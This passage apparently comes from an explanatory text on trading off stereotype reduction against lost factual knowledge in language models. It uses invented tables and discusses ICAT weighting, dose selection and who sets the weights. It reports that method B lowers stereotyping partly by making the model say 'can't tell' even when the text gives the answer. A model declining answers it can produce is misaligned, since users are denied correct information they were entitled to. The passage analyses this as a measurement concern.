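| B, high dose | 30% | 94% | 73% | 68% | 62% |

At the high dose of A, the model loses almost a third of its correct answers about group statistics, while its score on unrelated knowledge falls by one point. Someone who tested only stereotypes and general knowledge would miss this loss and recommend A. The random direction has almost no effect, so moving the activations that far doesn't alone explain the losses.

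The methods are best compared at their medium doses, where both reduce stereotyped inferences to 40%. There, B scores 5 points higher than A on group statistics, 2 points higher on definitional facts, and the same on the other two sets. B's lead on group statistics is larger at the high doses (68% to 52%), but A also removes more stereotyping at those doses. On the medium-dose averages, B is the better choice however much the engineer values each kind of fact.

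The remaining checks, again with invented numbers, complicate the choice between the medium doses:

| Measure (invented data) | None | A, medium dose | B, medium dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score on definitional facts | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| "Can't tell" when the text gives the answer | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Particular facts about the worst-affected group | 72% | 69% | 58% |
| Lost answers that return in a forced choice | – | 20% | 75% |

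B's stereotyping score is low partly because the model declines to answer, even when the text gives the answer. Most of the answers lost under B return when the model has to choose, so the model can still produce them but mainly doesn't give them. Most of the answers lost under A don't return, and the engineer would need probes or relearning tests to find out whether that knowledge is gone or still stored but not used. Both methods score 78% on particular facts overall, but the worst-affected group loses 14 points under B and 3 under A.

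If the engineer needs to reduce stereotyped inferences to 30%, even the averages no longer show that one method is better. A has no measured dose at that level, but interpolating halfway between its medium and high doses gives about 91.5% on definitional facts, 76% on particular facts, 59% on group statistics and 64.5% on unrelated knowledge. B is better on definitional facts and group statistics but worse on the other two, so the choice depends on how much each kind of fact matters.

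### Who sets the weights

At the 30% level, the losses add up to 27 points for A and 21 for B, so B does less damage if every kind of fact counts equally. If particular facts count three times as much as the others, both methods lose 35 points, and with any higher weight A does less damage. The measurements are the same in each case, so they can't determine which weight is right.

Every combined score contains such weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately. Nadeem and colleagues derived ICAT from three conditions: an ideal model scores 100, a fully biased one scores 0, and one that answers at random scores 50. The formula would still meet these conditions if it squared the fairness term, min(SS, 100 − SS)/50, or took its square root. In the earlier example of two models with an ICAT of 72, one had a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, while the other had 80 and 55. With the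 squared term they score 57.6 and 64.8, so the less biased model ranks higher, but with the square root they score 80.5 and 75.9, which reverses the order.

Weights also influence an intervention before anyone evaluates it. Goyal and Daumé chose each method's dose using the model's rate of compliance with harmless requests minus its rate of compliance with harmful ones. This weights the two rates equally, although answering a harmful request may do much more harm than needlessly refusing a harmless one. When training FAST, Chen and colleagues set a weight for keeping the model's other predictions unchanged. With that weight at zero, the stereotype score was an almost perfect 50.03, but BERT kept its original answer on only 43.8% of gender facts. They chose a weight of 40, which gave a stereotype score of 51.2 and kept 95.8% of the answers. That choice was easy because bias increased only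 slightly and the model kept far more of its original answers.

The right weights depend partly on what people use the model for. Suppose a recruitment tool handles 5,000 questions about individuals for every 50 about group statistics. By the invented figures, A's medium dose would prevent 1,000 stereotyped answers and add four or five wrong statistics. In a reference tool with the proportions reversed, it would prevent ten stereotyped answers and add 450 wrong statistics. The intervention would probably be worthwhile in the recruitment tool and harmful in the reference tool.

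Some errors do more harm than others, so counting them isn't enough. A false statistic in a medical answer may do more harm than a hundred wrong pronouns, and a stereotyped judgement about a job applicant may keep them from being hired. The engineer who builds the intervention can estimate how often these errors occur but has no special authority to decide how to weigh them. The organisation that deploys the model is responsible for that decision, and it should consult people the errors would harm, including those in the worst-affected group.

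Some organisations may refuse to trade truthful knowledge for less stereotyping. They might require that accuracy on definitional facts stay above 95%, or that no group's score fall by more than 5 points, however much stereotyping a method removes. A weighted average can't enforce such limits, because a large enough gain elsewhere can offset the loss. An organisation should set its limits and weights before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a preferred method. Researchers can't know every future use, so they should publish the separate scores at every dose and let others apply their own limits and weights.
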